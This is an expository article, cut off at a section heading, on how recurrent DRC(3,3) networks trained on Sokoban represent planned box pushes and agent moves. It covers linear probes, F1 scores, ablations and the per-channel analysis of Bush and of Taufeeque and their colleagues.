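# Box-movement and agent-movement channels in recurrent Sokoban agents

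## Sokoban and the network that plays it

Sokoban is a Japanese puzzle game from the early 1980s in which the player walks around a small walled grid and pushes boxes onto marked squares. AI researchers use it as a benchmark for planning because one careless push can make a level unsolvable long before the mistake becomes obvious. They usually build programs that play it well by supplying a model of the game and a search procedure that tries out moves in the model first. In *An Investigation of Model-Free Planning* (2019), Guez, Mirza and colleagues at the AI company DeepMind instead trained a fairly ordinary neural network with neither. They used reinforcement learning, which is trial and error with rewards for good outcomes. The network outplayed the specialised planning networks they compared it with, and it solved more levels when they made it wait before its first move.

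That second result raised the question of whether the network had learned to plan internally. Two later groups trained networks of the same design and examined their internal activity. Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, and Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting learned search*, both found numbers in the network's memory that indicate, for each square, whether the agent will push a box there and whether it will walk there.

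### The puzzle and its levels

The player, which the papers call the agent, moves one square at a time up, down, left or right, and cannot move through walls. If the square ahead holds a box, the agent pushes the box one square in the same direction, unless a wall or another box blocks it. The agent cannot pull boxes. It solves the level when every box is on a target, and any box may go on any target.

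Most of Sokoban's difficulty comes from the ban on pulling boxes. A box in a corner stays there for good, since the agent would have to stand inside a wall to push it out. A box against the outer wall can slide along that wall but never leave it, so it can't reach a target unless one lies along the same wall. Joseph Culberson showed in 1997 that Sokoban is PSPACE-complete, so it is among the hardest problems a computer can solve using memory that grows polynomially with the size of the input.

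Bush and colleagues built a set of "Cutoff" levels, in which one box starts next to a target at the mouth of a corridor, and a second box and target are at the far end. The agent starts close to the first box and can immediately push it onto its target, but this blocks the corridor and makes the second box unreachable. To solve the level, the agent must first push the near box out of the way. The network failed all 200 of these levels when it had to act immediately, but solved the vast majority when it first stood still for some steps.

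The agent earns 1 point for putting a box on a target, loses 1 for taking a box off, and earns 10 for finishing the level. It also loses 0.1 per step for the network of Taufeeque and colleagues (Guez and colleagues give 0.01), and it normally has 120 steps before the attempt ends. The immediate reward therefore encourages the push that plugs the corridor, even though that push prevents the agent from finishing the level and earning the 10 points.

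The levels come from Boxoban, a collection that Guez and colleagues generated by computer and released. Every level has four boxes and four targets on a 10×10 grid. The outer ring is always wall, leaving an 8×8 playing area. The collection has three sets: unfiltered, medium and hard. The unfiltered set has 900,000 training levels and 100,000 test levels, all straight from the generator. For the medium set, Guez and colleagues took a small network that solved about 95% of unfiltered levels, generated new levels, and kept only those the network failed to solve in ten attempts. For the hard set, they trained a stronger network on a mixture of unfiltered and medium levels, then kept the first 3,332 levels from a separate medium batch that this network failed to solve in ten attempts. "Hard" therefore means hard for earlier networks of this family, not long to solve or hard for people. The unfiltered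 set also contains a few difficult levels, because nobody removed them.

### From observation to action

The design is called Deep Repeated ConvLSTM, or DRC. The two numbers after the name are the number of recurrent layers and the number of times the network runs them before each move, so DRC(3,3) has three layers and runs them three times. A step is one move of the game, in which the network receives one observation and chooses one action. A tick is one of the three passes through the layers within a step.

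The network represents the board as a stack of grids, called channels, that each hold one number per square. Its basic operation is convolution. To compute a new number for a square, the network takes the numbers in a small patch around that square in every input channel, multiplies each by a learned weight, and adds the products. The grid of weights is called a kernel. The network applies the same kernel at every square, so it can use what it learns in one part of the board elsewhere.

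The network of Taufeeque and colleagues begins with an encoder of two convolutional layers with 4×4 kernels, which turns the three colour values of each square into 32 channels. Three recurrent layers follow, each with 32 channels and 3×3 kernels. Each is a ConvLSTM, a grid-shaped version of the long short-term memory (LSTM). The LSTM is a recurrent unit from 1997 that keeps an internal store and uses learned gates to control what enters and leaves it.

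Within each tick, the first layer updates its state, then the second layer updates using the first layer's new output, and the third using the second's. The third layer's output goes back to the first layer at the next tick. Every layer also receives the encoded observation and its own previous output at every tick. With three layers and three ticks, the network makes nine layer updates in sequence before each move. Each step starts from the final state of the previous one, so a computation that does not finish in one step can continue in the following ones.

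A 3×3 kernel can carry information only one square per update, which is slow on a board ten squares wide. Guez and colleagues therefore added a shortcut called pool-and-inject. The network takes each channel's maximum and mean over the whole board, mixes them linearly, and supplies the result to every square at the next tick. The researchers also added an input grid with ones along the border and zeros inside, which helps the kernels locate the edge. Without pool-and-inject, the network learned more slowly at first but eventually performed just as well. Its results were slightly worse and varied more when the link from the last layer back to the first was removed.

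After the third tick, the final layers flatten the third layer's output into a list of 3,200 numbers (10×10 squares, 32 channels) and pass it through 256 hidden units. They output a score for each of the four moves and a value, which is an estimate of future reward. These final layers contain about 0.8 million of the network's 1.29 million weights. All computation on the grid, including any planning, uses fewer than half a million weights.

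DRC(3,3) has no built-in component that simulates the game or compares sequences of moves. Guez and colleagues tested it against several networks that do have such components. After a billion training steps, a network built to imitate value iteration, a classic planning algorithm, solved 56% of unfiltered test levels, and one that simulates the game with a learned model solved 84%. DRC(3,3) solved 99%. But a large feedforward network with no planning components solved 96%, so a high score on these levels is weak evidence of planning.

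Every layer's memory keeps the shape of the board, which is the design's most useful property for interpreting the network. Each channel has exactly one position per square at every tick, so each of the 96 channels across the three layers can be drawn over the level. Kernels can shift information between positions, so training does not force a position to hold information about its own square. In the network of Taufeeque and colleagues, many channels are offset by a square or two, and the researchers correct for this before drawing them. The correspondence is still close enough to read a plan from single squares.

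### Inside one layer

Each layer keeps two memories. The cell state $c$ is the internal store, and the hidden state $h$ is what the layer passes on to other computations. Write $e$ for the encoded observation, $h_{\text{below}}$ for the current hidden state of the layer below, and $h_{\text{old}}$ and $c_{\text{old}}$ for the layer's own memories from the previous tick. The update that Taufeeque and colleagues give uses four gates, $i$, $j$, $f$ and $o$. Each gate $g$ starts from a weighted sum $z_g$ of the same three inputs (pool-and-inject and the border grid are left out here, as in their paper):

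$$z_g = W_{g,1} * e + W_{g,2} * h_{\text{below}} + W_{g,3} * h_{\text{old}} + b_g$$

The gates and the two memories then follow:

$$i = \tanh(z_i), \qquad j = \sigma(z_j)$$

$$f = \sigma(z_f), \qquad o = \tanh(z_o)$$

$$c = f \odot c_{\text{old}} + i \odot j$$

$$h = o \odot \tanh(c)$$

Here $*$ is convolution, and $\odot$ multiplies two stacks of grids number by number. The sigmoid $\sigma$ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1, and $\tanh$ maps it to a value between −1 and 1. Training sets the kernels $W$ and the constants $b$ separately for each layer. The first layer has no layer below it, so it uses the third layer's hidden state from the previous tick as $h_{\text{below}}$.

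Each of the four gates sums inputs from the observation, the layer below and the layer's own recent state. The $i$ gate computes candidate content for the cell state, which can be positive or negative. The $j$ gate sets how much of that content is added, from none to all. The $f$ gate, or forget gate, sets how much of the old content is kept. The new cell state is the sum of the kept content and the added content. The $o$ gate then scales the cell state to produce the hidden state.

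Taufeeque and colleagues use $j$ for the input gate, which Guez and colleagues call $i$. Guez and colleagues give the proposed content no letter of its own. The output gate itself also differs, with a sigmoid in the equations Guez and colleagues published and a tanh in the network of Taufeeque and colleagues. A sigmoid can only shrink the value read from the cell state, whereas a tanh can also reverse its sign. A large negative number in the hidden state of the tanh network can therefore be as meaningful as a large positive one, and some channels do mark their squares with negative numbers.

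### Extra computation before the first move

In a thinking step, the network receives the same observation again and computes as usual, but the experimenters discard the move it picks. The board therefore stays the same while the network runs three more ticks. Guez and colleagues tested five trained networks on the same 5,000 medium levels, adding up to ten thinking steps at the start of each level, and success rose by about 5%. A plain LSTM without the grid structure showed no such gain.

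The later network shows the same effect. With six thinking steps, Taufeeque and colleagues report, its success rate rose from 76.6% to 81.3% on medium levels and from 42.8% to 49.7% on hard ones. On unfiltered levels there was little left to gain, and the rate went from 99.3% to 99.7%. That works out to about a fifth fewer failures on medium levels and an eighth fewer on hard ones. The effect is real but modest, and most levels that defeat the network still defeat it after a wait. (These rates belong to a network that trained only on unfiltered levels. Guez and colleagues got 91.5% on medium levels from a DRC(3,3) that trained on medium levels directly.)

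To find where the gain comes from, an earlier paper on this network, *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban* (Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues, 2024), examined the medium levels that the network solved with six thinking steps but failed without them. Without the thinking steps, the network pushed the first box onto a target about four steps too early on these levels. As on the Cutoff levels, it took a quick reward that blocked the rest of the puzzle. Levels that needed more thinking steps also tended to have longer optimal solutions. Past 16 thinking steps, the success rate falls slightly.

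The agent also delays without prompting. Early in a level, it sometimes walks in a small loop without touching a box, even though every step reduces its reward. When the same researchers forced it to take six thinking steps at the start, about 75% of the loops in the first five steps disappeared. This is consistent with the agent using the loops as thinking time.

All of this evidence is behavioural. Guez and colleagues deliberately took this approach, which they called behaviourist, and measured planning by what an agent does, not how it does it. Bush and colleagues replied that other mechanisms, such as a complicated set of learned rules of thumb, might produce the same behaviour. The objection seems fair, because a network that doesn't plan, but whose memory needs a few ticks to settle after a new level appears, would also play better after a pause. Telling the two apart requires looking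 at the memory itself, and the plan that researchers decode from it does improve during thinking steps.

### Two networks of one design

The two groups that looked did not examine the same network. Both trained a DRC(3,3) on unfiltered Boxoban levels, and the results differ in several ways:

| | Bush and colleagues | Taufeeque and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Training | 250 million steps | 2 billion steps |
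| Input | 8×8 symbolic grid, seven numbers per square | 10×10 RGB image, one pixel per square |
| Encoder kernels | 3×3 | 4×4 |
| Positions in each channel | 64 | 100 |
| Memory read | Cell state | Hidden state |

The difference in board size matters little, since the extra ring of 36 squares is always wall. The difference in training matters more. The second network had eight times as much training, so the two networks' internal representations may not be equally sharp or tidy. Channel numbers also don't carry over between the networks. Taufeeque and colleagues name channels by layer, memory and number, counting from zero, so L1H17 is channel 17 of the hidden state in the second layer. Channel 17 in the other network may do something unrelated, because each training run starts from random weights and the role of each channel develops separately in each run.

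Agreement between the groups is therefore more informative than agreement between two analyses of a single network, but the groups are not wholly independent. Adrià Garriga-Alonso of the research organisation FAR.AI co-wrote the paper by Bush and colleagues and both papers by Taufeeque and colleagues. The 2024 Taufeeque paper also adapted the spatial layout of its probes, and some of the labels, from Bush and colleagues.

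### Probes, scores, ablations and interventions

A linear probe is a simple classifier trained to predict a label from a network's activations, the numbers in its memory at a given moment. It computes one weighted sum of the activations for each possible label and picks the label with the largest sum. Researchers use a simple classifier because it can do little more than read off information already in the activations, while a powerful one might work out the label from the raw position. As a further check, Bush and colleagues train the same kind of probe on the observation alone to see how well it predicts the label without the network.

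The papers score these probes with F1 rather than accuracy, because on most squares of a Sokoban board no box will be pushed again, and a probe that predicted "never" everywhere would have high accuracy. F1 combines precision, the share of the probe's positive predictions that are correct, with recall, the share of true cases that the probe identifies, and it is high only when both are high. Macro F1 is the unweighted average of the F1 scores for each label, so a rare direction counts as much as the common "never".

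A single channel gives a number at each square rather than a classification, so Taufeeque and colleagues measure its accuracy with AUC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. AUC is the probability that a randomly chosen square where the event will happen has a higher number than a randomly chosen square where it will not. A useless channel scores 50% and a perfect one 100%.

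Neither score can show that the network uses the information. Ablation tests this by removing part of the network's activity and measuring the drop in performance. In mean-ablation, researchers replace an activation with its average over many episodes, which removes its information about the current level. Taufeeque and colleagues did this to the memories and gates of all three layers at the first tick of every step. Performance fell by about 21% when they ablated the cell state and by under 3% when they ablated the forget gate. When they ablated the hidden state, or any one of the $i$, $j$ and $o$ gates, the network solved no levels. The hidden state is evidently the memory that matters from one step to the next, which is why they concentrate on it. This does not cast doubt on Bush and colleagues' cell-state readings, because the hidden state is the cell state after one tanh and one gate,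 and the two look very similar on inspection, at least in the network where researchers have compared them.

An intervention sets an activation to a chosen value instead of erasing it. Researchers might raise the activation that represents "push this box left" at one square, let the network keep running, and check whether the agent pushes the box left. This is the most direct of these tools for testing whether a representation drives behaviour, because an activation can predict the agent's decisions perfectly even if changing it has no effect on them.

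## Linear probes that predict pushes and moves at each square

Researchers have to choose a probe's label before they train it, so Bush and colleagues first had to guess how the network would represent a plan. In Sokoban, what happens on a square depends on the squares around it, and the network's memory has one position for every square. They therefore guessed that the plan would consist of predictions about single squares, with the cell state at each position holding the predictions for the matching square.

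### Two labels with five classes each

Bush and colleagues defined two labels for each square. Box push direction is the direction in which the agent will next push a box off the square. Agent approach direction is the direction of the agent's next move onto the square. Each label has five classes: UP, DOWN, LEFT, RIGHT and NEVER. NEVER means that no such push or move will happen in the rest of the episode.

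The agent label LEFT means that the agent moves left onto the square, although the paper's wording leaves some doubt. One sentence gives this label to a square that the agent steps onto "from the left", which would make it a move to the right. But the same passage equates the classes with the agent's movement directions, and the figures show the labels as arrows that join into paths for the agent to follow. If LEFT meant arriving from the left, the arrows would point backwards along those paths. The probe scores would be the same under either reading, because swapping the names of two classes does not change how well a probe separates them, but the reading matters to anyone who uses the probe to steer the agent.

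A small made-up level shows how the labels work. The level is a corridor one square high and seven squares long, with a target at each end, a box next to each target, and the agent in the middle. The agent can start with either box without needing extra moves. If it goes left first, it walks to square 3, then steps onto square 2, pushing the box onto the target at square 1. Then it walks right to square 6, pushing the other box onto the target at square 7.

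| Square | Contents at the start | Box push direction | Agent approach direction at the start | Agent approach direction after one move |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | target | NEVER | NEVER | NEVER |
| 2 | box | LEFT | LEFT | LEFT |
| 3 | floor | NEVER | LEFT | RIGHT |
| 4 | agent | NEVER | RIGHT | RIGHT |
| 5 | floor | NEVER | RIGHT | RIGHT |
| 6 | box | RIGHT | RIGHT | RIGHT |
| 7 | target | NEVER | NEVER | NEVER |

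The agent's first move, onto square 3, changes only that square's agent label, from LEFT to RIGHT, because the agent will be walking right the next time it steps there. The box labels stay the same because the agent has not pushed anything yet. Its second move pushes the left box off square 2, and both labels on that square become NEVER. If the agent will cross a square twice, its agent label gives only the direction of the next crossing.

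If the agent had gone right first, the box labels at the start would be the same. Only the agent label on square 4 would change, from RIGHT to LEFT. The box labels therefore give each box's route but not which box moves first.

These labels depend on what this particular network goes on to do, not just on the board, so researchers have to let it play the episode to the end and then assign the labels backwards. A probe that predicts the labels is therefore predicting the network's behaviour, which may include mistakes, rather than the correct solution.

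### The probes and their training data

The simplest probe uses only the activations at the square in question. Let $g_{x,y}$ be the 32 numbers in one layer's cell state at position $(x,y)$. For each class $k$, the probe has a vector $w_k$ of 32 learned weights and computes a score:

$$l_k(x,y) = w_k \cdot g_{x,y}$$

The probe has 32 weights for each of the five classes, or 160 in total. It uses the same weights at every square, so it cannot learn that pushes are more common in some parts of the board than in others. Bush and colleagues call this a 1×1 probe. Their 3×3 probe also receives the activations at the eight surrounding positions, so it has 288 inputs and 1,440 weights.

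The researchers trained separate probes for each of the three layers, always on the cell state after the third tick. The training data came from 3,000 episodes on unfiltered training levels, or about 106,600 board positions with 64 labelled squares each. The test data came from 1,000 episodes on unfiltered validation levels, or about 25,700 positions, which neither the network nor the probes had trained on. Overfitting is not a serious worry with so few weights and so many examples. They trained every probe five times from different random starting weights, and for the 1×1 probes the standard deviation of each F1 score was below 0.001. These repeats all used the same network, so they don't measure how much the scores would differ on a second network.

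The baseline probes receive the observation instead of the cell state. The observation represents each square with seven numbers, exactly one of which is 1. The position of the 1 shows whether the square is a wall, empty floor, a box, the agent, an empty target, a box on a target or the agent on a target. A 1×1 baseline probe can therefore only assign one fixed class to each of these seven kinds of square.

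### Scores for pushes and moves

With precision $P$ and recall $R$, the F1 of a class is:

$$F_1 = \frac{2PR}{P+R}$$

For example, when the 1×1 probe on the second layer predicts that the agent will push a box up, it is right 90.5% of the time, and it finds 92.0% of the squares where this happens, for an F1 of 0.913. The table gives the 1×1 probes' F1 scores for box pushes in the second layer and agent moves in the third, along with the matching baselines. The last row gives the average over the five classes.

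| Class | Box pushes, second layer | Box pushes, observation only | Agent moves, third layer | Agent moves, observation only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NEVER | 0.994 | 0.963 | 0.985 | 0.905 |
| UP | 0.913 | 0 | 0.840 | 0 |
| DOWN | 0.926 | 0 | 0.826 | 0 |
| LEFT | 0.925 | 0 | 0.796 | 0 |
| RIGHT | 0.916 | 0.308 | 0.813 | 0.226 |
| Macro F1 | 0.935 | 0.254 | 0.852 | 0.226 |

The baseline for box pushes scores 0.963 on NEVER while missing almost every push. A probe that predicted NEVER on every square would have a macro F1 just under 0.2, so the baselines barely improve on it.

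The baseline probe has to assign the same class to all squares that hold a loose box. It most likely predicts RIGHT for those squares and NEVER for almost all others, which would explain its odd success with RIGHT. Its precision on RIGHT is 27%, about what one would expect if boxes go in each of the four directions equally often. The precision is identical for the two labels, which also fits this explanation, because the agent can only step onto a box's square by pushing the box off it, so the two labels always agree on a square with a box.

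The 1×1 baseline is thus very weak, which partly explains the gap between 0.93 and 0.25. The 3×3 baseline is a better comparison because it can learn that a box with walls above and below can only move sideways. It reaches 0.52 for box pushes and 0.46 for agent moves. A 1×1 probe on the cell state still scores much higher in every layer, even though its input covers one square instead of nine.

Box pushes are easier to decode than agent moves in all three layers. The agent often has several equally short ways to walk from one push to the next, and the network may not choose one until the agent gets there, whereas a box's route usually matters to the solution. In examples from individual levels, Bush and colleagues found far fewer mistakes in the decoded box routes than in the decoded walking routes, where most mistakes were a few wrong arrows on stretches where the agent was not pushing a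 box. They suspect from this that the network plans mainly in terms of boxes and fills in the walking where it needs to.

To draw such examples, Bush and colleagues applied a probe at every position of the cell state, which produces a map of arrows for the whole board. The probe classifies each square separately, so nothing in it forces the arrows to form a path. They still tend to join up, and the box arrows tend to lead from a particular box to a particular target. Sometimes the map shows a complete solution early in the episode. But the researchers chose many of these boards because the plan in at least one layer was complete, so we can't use the drawings to estimate how often that happens.

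The F1 scores also do not measure whether a probe recovers whole routes, because they are calculated over individual squares. If a probe had a 92% chance of finding each push and its errors were independent, it would recover a ten-push route without a gap only about 43% of the time. Real errors probably cluster, which would leave more routes intact, but a macro F1 of 0.93 is still compatible with a fair number of broken routes.

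### Evidence that the information is at the square itself

A convolutional network could spread information about one square over several neighbouring positions. To test this, Bush and colleagues compared probes of different sizes. If the memory at a position held only part of the information about its square, a probe that also received the surrounding positions should do much better. These are the macro F1 scores for both sizes, averaged from the scores that the paper gives for each class:

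| | First layer | Second layer | Third layer | Observation only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Box pushes, 1×1 | 0.87 | 0.93 | 0.87 | 0.25 |
| Box pushes, 3×3 | 0.94 | 0.95 | 0.94 | 0.52 |
| Agent moves, 1×1 | 0.80 | 0.86 | 0.85 | 0.23 |
| Agent moves, 3×3 | 0.88 | 0.89 | 0.90 | 0.46 |

The larger patch doubles the baseline's score but adds only 0.01 to 0.08 to the scores from the cell state. With 5×5 and 7×7 patches, the cell-state probes again gain little compared with the baseline. The 1×1 cell-state probe already recovers most of the information that the larger probes do, so most of it must be at the square itself.

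The fit is closest in the second layer, where the neighbours add almost nothing for box pushes. In the first and third layers, they close about half the gap to a perfect score. Some gain is likely even if every position holds its own label, because the agent pushes boxes along connected routes. If the square to the left shows a push to the right, a box is about to arrive here, so this square is more likely to have a push of its own. Some channels may also be shifted by a square, as researchers found in the other network. A 1×1 probe would miss the information in a shifted channel, but a 3×3 probe would cover the square that holds it.

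Both labels can be decoded from all three layers, though the box scores peak in the second. Bush and colleagues took this as a sign that the network refines one plan from layer to layer.

### Rival labels

Many related labels would also score well, so a high score for one label does not show that it best describes what the network stores. Bush and colleagues tried three alternative labels.

The researchers first removed the directions from the labels, leaving only whether the agent will step onto a square again, or push a box off it again. Probes predicted these simpler labels only modestly better than the original ones. The improvement should have been much larger if the network marked important squares without storing directions. Part of the improvement comes from macro F1 weighting all classes equally, so the easy class NEVER makes up half of the average with two classes and a fifth with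 five. The researchers suggest that the rest may come from squares where the network encodes that the agent will visit but not yet what it will do there.

The original labels are also asymmetric, since one records how the agent enters a square and the other how a box leaves it. Bush and colleagues therefore tested the reverse labels, the direction in which the agent leaves a square and the direction in which a box enters it. With 1×1 probes, the original labels did better than the reverse ones, moderately for the agent and slightly for boxes.

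The original choice matches the rules of the game, because the agent pushes a box off a square by moving onto that square. In the corridor example, the agent enters square 2 moving left, which pushes the box left, and later leaves the square moving right, so only the direction of entry matches the push. But on a straight stretch the agent enters and leaves every square in the same direction, so the two versions differ only at turns, reversals and the ends of a route. The comparison could therefore have produced little more than small differences in score, which are weak evidence that the network stores one version and not the other.

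The third alternative was that the network stores a timetable, with the next action in one place, the action after that in another, and so on. Bush and colleagues trained probes to predict the agent's action up to 10 steps ahead. These probes received a layer's whole cell state, because the timing of an action is not a property of any single square. The cell state contains 2,048 numbers and there are five possible actions (including staying still), so each probe has 10,240 weights, 64 times as many as a 1×1 probe. The probes did only slightly better than a baseline that used the raw observation. Bush and colleagues concluded that the network does not represent its future actions in this linear form, and that the timetable hypothesis is false.

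This result is evidence against a list of timed actions that a linear probe could read from one layer after the third tick. The memory could still contain the information needed to work out the sequence. Finding the next move from the map of arrows requires locating the agent and then looking at the arrows beside it. A linear probe adds up contributions from the whole board and cannot count only the arrows near the agent, so it would fail even if the map fixed the agent's entire route.

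The comparison with the 1×1 probes is also uneven. Each board state provides 64 training examples for a 1×1 probe but only one for a whole-board probe. The whole-board probe must also learn separate weights for every part of the board.

Linear probes can still recover at least some information about which box comes first, even though the box routes alone do not contain it. In 2024, Taufeeque and colleagues trained a probe on the other network to pick out the box that the agent will move next, and it reached an F1 of 74.2%. A similar probe for the next target to receive a box reached 54.3%.

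### The 2024 probes on the other network

The main probes that Taufeeque and colleagues trained in 2024 predict the directions of box and agent movements from a single square's activations, as the 1×1 probes do, but they also take the hidden state as input along with the cell state. The input usually covers all three layers, which makes 192 numbers per square. The agent label also differs, as it is the direction in which the agent next leaves the square. This version of the label did somewhat worse in the other group's comparison.

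The researchers trained the probes on hard levels, leaving out the first five steps of every episode because the plan is still forming then. They tested on 1,000 medium levels, where the box probe reached an F1 of 86.4% and the agent probe 72.3%. They released both probes on Hugging Face. Each is a logistic regression stored in a 4.6-kilobyte file.

These figures are not comparable with the higher ones that Bush and colleagues reported. Taufeeque and colleagues pooled the counts from all classes to compute a single F1, whereas Bush and colleagues used macro F1, which averages the separate class scores. Taufeeque and colleagues also used harder test levels and a different network. In both networks, however, a linear probe predicts the movements of boxes better than those of the agent.

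Taufeeque and colleagues also trained a probe, with less success, to detect whether the agent was walking in one of its time-wasting loops. It scored 31.0%, compared with 12.8% for always answering yes, and they concluded that the network does not represent whether it is in a loop. This result makes the successful probes somewhat more informative, because it shows that a linear probe on this network can fail.

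### Information that the network may not use

A probe can find information that plays no part in the network's decisions, which is the standard objection to probing. The baseline comparison does not answer this objection, since it only shows that the probe isn't computing the label from the visible surroundings of a square.

The objection has some force here because the network that Bush and colleagues studied plays well. It solves 97.3% of unfiltered test levels, so most of its pushes belong to a good solution. Suppose its memory at some square encoded only that pushing a box left from there is part of a good solution. A probe for "the agent will push a box left from here" would score almost as well. The network could have learned to compute that fact to estimate future reward, and its choice of action might not depend on it at all.

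Another limitation of the baseline is that its probe gets only the raw observation at one square. The cell state comes from many layers of convolution, which gather information from the surrounding board whether or not training has shaped them for planning. A probe on an untrained network of the same design would be a fairer comparison. Probes on successive training checkpoints partly provide this comparison, and their scores rise as the network learns.

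The 2024 results show that a probe can predict moves reasonably well without giving reliable control over them. When Taufeeque and colleagues edited the activations so that the agent probe indicated a different move, the agent made that move only 7.1% of the time on average. Bush and colleagues likewise treat probing as the first of three steps. They then watch the plan form and use the probe's weight vectors to change it.

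A failed probe is just as hard to interpret. The information might be present in a form that no weighted sum can extract, or spread over positions that the probe does not receive. Bush and colleagues acknowledge that they assume neither is the case, and note that researchers may need to drop these assumptions for other networks.

Probes also find only what researchers choose to label, and researchers can't tell from a good score which of the 32 channels hold the information, because the probe mixes all of them. Taufeeque and colleagues got a clue in 2024 by training versions of their probes with stronger pressure to set weights to zero. A box probe that kept only 63 of its 960 weights still scored 73.1%, so a small part of the memory was enough to recover much of the plan.

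## The channels that hold box pushes and agent moves

Taufeeque and colleagues studied the same network in 2025 and looked, without a probe, for the channels that hold the plan. They drew all 96 channels of the hidden state over levels while the network played, guessed what each one marked, and then tested the guesses. They could interpret most of the channels by eye.

In their idealised example, the agent pushes a box down twice and then right twice. With columns labelled A to D from the left and rows 1 to 4 from the top, the box starts on B2 and the target is on D4. A channel for downward pushes is active on B2 and B3, the squares the box leaves by moving down. A channel for rightward pushes is active on B4 and C4. No box channel is active on D4, because the box stays there.

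If the agent starts on B1, the rules of the game fix its shortest walk. After the two pushes down it stands on B3, and it has to go around to A4 before it can push the box right. These are the marks that the whole solution would leave in ideal channels:

| Move | Box | Box-movement mark | Agent | Agent-movement mark |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | B2 to B3 | down, on B2 | B1 to B2 | down, on B1 |
| 2 | B3 to B4 | down, on B3 | B2 to B3 | down, on B2 |
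| 3 | stays | none | B3 to A3 | left, on B3 |
| 4 | stays | none | A3 to A4 | down, on A3 |
| 5 | B4 to C4 | right, on B4 | A4 to B4 | right, on A4 |
| 6 | C4 to D4 | right, on C4 | B4 to C4 | right, on B4 |

All ten marks are present at the start. They don't record move numbers, so the order comes from following them. *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* (Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues, 2026), the version of the study published at the machine-learning conference ICLR, describes a mark as meaning that when a box is on that square, it will move in the channel's direction. The box is on B2, so the mark there applies first. Once the box reaches B3, the mark on B3 applies.

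### Seven groups of channels

The researchers sorted the 96 channels into seven groups:

| Group | What the channels mark | Up | Down | Left | Right | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Box-movement | squares from which a box will go in one direction | 3 | 6 | 5 | 6 | 20 |
| Agent-movement | squares from which the agent will go in one direction | 3 | 2 | 1 | 4 | 10 |
| Combined-path | moves in two or more directions | | | | | 29 |
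| Grid next-action (GNA) | the immediate move, on the agent's square | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 4 |
| Pooled next-action (PNA) | the immediate move, on every square | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 4 |
| Entity | targets, and in some channels boxes or the agent | | | | | 8 |
| Unlabelled | nothing the researchers could identify | | | | | 21 |

The 59 path channels hold the plan and consist of the box-movement, agent-movement and combined-path channels. The remaining 37 are the next-action, entity and unlabelled channels. The next-action channels concern only the agent's immediate move, so they count as a readout of the plan rather than part of it.

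Among the box-movement channels, L0H13 marks pushes up, L1H17 pushes down, L1H27 pushes left and L1H13 pushes right. L1H18 marks the agent's moves down. The first layer has 19 path channels and each of the others has 20, but the mix of channel types changes from layer to layer. Nine of the 20 box-movement channels are in the first layer and only four in the third. All eight next-action channels are in the third layer, the only one that feeds the final layers directly. Eleven of the 21 unlabelled channels are in the first layer and only two in the third.

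The number of channels differs by direction, even though the rules of Sokoban treat all four directions alike. This is probably an accident of this training run. The researchers give two reasons why having several channels for one direction helps. Each layer can extend a path by one square, so channels in successive layers let the path grow by several squares within a step. Some channels also hold moves further in the future than others.

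Seventy-five of the 96 channels in the table have a label, so it is fair to call most of them interpretable, but they vary considerably in quality. Without the combined-path channels, which need a description of several parts, 46 remain, just under half of the total. The researchers' informal notes on each channel are less tidy than the table, and many end in a question mark. L1H15 is in the box-right group but mainly marks pushes that finish on a target, and marks them more strongly the closer they are to it. L0H9, in the same group, also responds to the positions of the agent and the boxes.

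The combined-path group is the most mixed. L1H20 marks every box move in the near future, in any direction. L1H4 takes positive values for pushes to the left and negative values for pushes to the right. L2H17 responds more strongly to targets than to the squares that boxes will cross, so it could almost as well be classed as an entity channel. The notes for L1H2 and L1H23 list only pushes to the left, so both seem to be box-movement channels.

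Two channels in this group also appear to track time. In L1H9, the values on the outer wall rise steadily during the episode. In L2H25, the value at a single position on the right-hand wall stays negative for the first half of the episode and then climbs, though the researchers were unsure whether it tracks time or expected reward. No move can take place on a wall, so the network can use those positions for something else without losing information about moves. A value at a given position therefore does not always describe the matching square.

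It is harder to say what the 21 unlabelled channels do. A table in the paper's appendix describes them as having no clear meaning and as "not very useful". The main text calls them heuristics and says that their activations sometimes matter, apparently on the more difficult levels. The main text's description is more cautious, and the notes also support it, since they list faint horizontal moves for L0H12 and some pushes that end at a target for L1H7.

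### Negative marks and shifted squares

The sign of a mark varies from channel to channel, so a raw channel drawn over a level is easy to misread. L1H13 is positive on the squares from which a box will go right. L1H17 is negative on the squares from which a box will go down, so a map that highlights only large positive numbers would miss its marks. L0H10 is negative where the agent will walk down and positive where it will walk up, and the researchers count it as an agent-down channel.

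The sign of a channel is mostly arbitrary. If we reversed the sign of a channel's output gate and of every weight that takes the channel as input, the network would compute almost exactly the same thing, so training doesn't strongly favor either sign. The exception is pool-and-inject, which takes the maximum over the board and so treats large positive and large negative numbers differently.

A channel's sign can also differ between its cell state and its hidden state. On squares from which a box will go down, L0H2 has negative candidate content, and therefore a negative cell state. Its output gate is also negative there, and multiplying the two gives a positive hidden state.

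Interpretability researchers have long doubted that single units of larger networks can be read in this way. But in October 2026, Cammarata argued in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that most neurons can now be understood, even in models with trillions of parameters. Shone and Dunlap (2026) found in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* that a language-model neuron contributes two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled. The Sokoban network is much easier to read, because each channel has one position per square and researchers can lay it over the board, so its readable channels provide little evidence about language models either way.

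Readers can also mistake which square a mark refers to, because only 25 of the 96 channels line up with the board. In the other 71, the mark for a square is shifted, nearly always one square up, one square left, or both. L1H5 has the largest shift, at two rows up and one column left, and L0H0 is the only channel whose marks are shifted down.

A shift of one square is enough to spoil a route. In the example above, L1H17 needs no correction, so its marks appear on B2 and B3, where they belong. The paper's table of shifts puts L1H13 one row too high, so the marks for B4 and C4 appear on B3 and C3. Without the correction, the map would show a box that turns right one square early, and B3 would carry marks for two directions at once. (The informal notes put L1H13 one square to the left instead. The two lists disagree about a few other channels as well, L1H14 among them, so it is worth checking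 the shift of a channel before relying on it.)

The encoder may explain part of this. Its 4×4 kernels have no centre square, so each layer's output cannot line up exactly with its input. Two such layers in a row can shift everything by about one square in the same direction. That would fit the general drift up and to the left, although the paper does not test it.

### A regression that checks the labels

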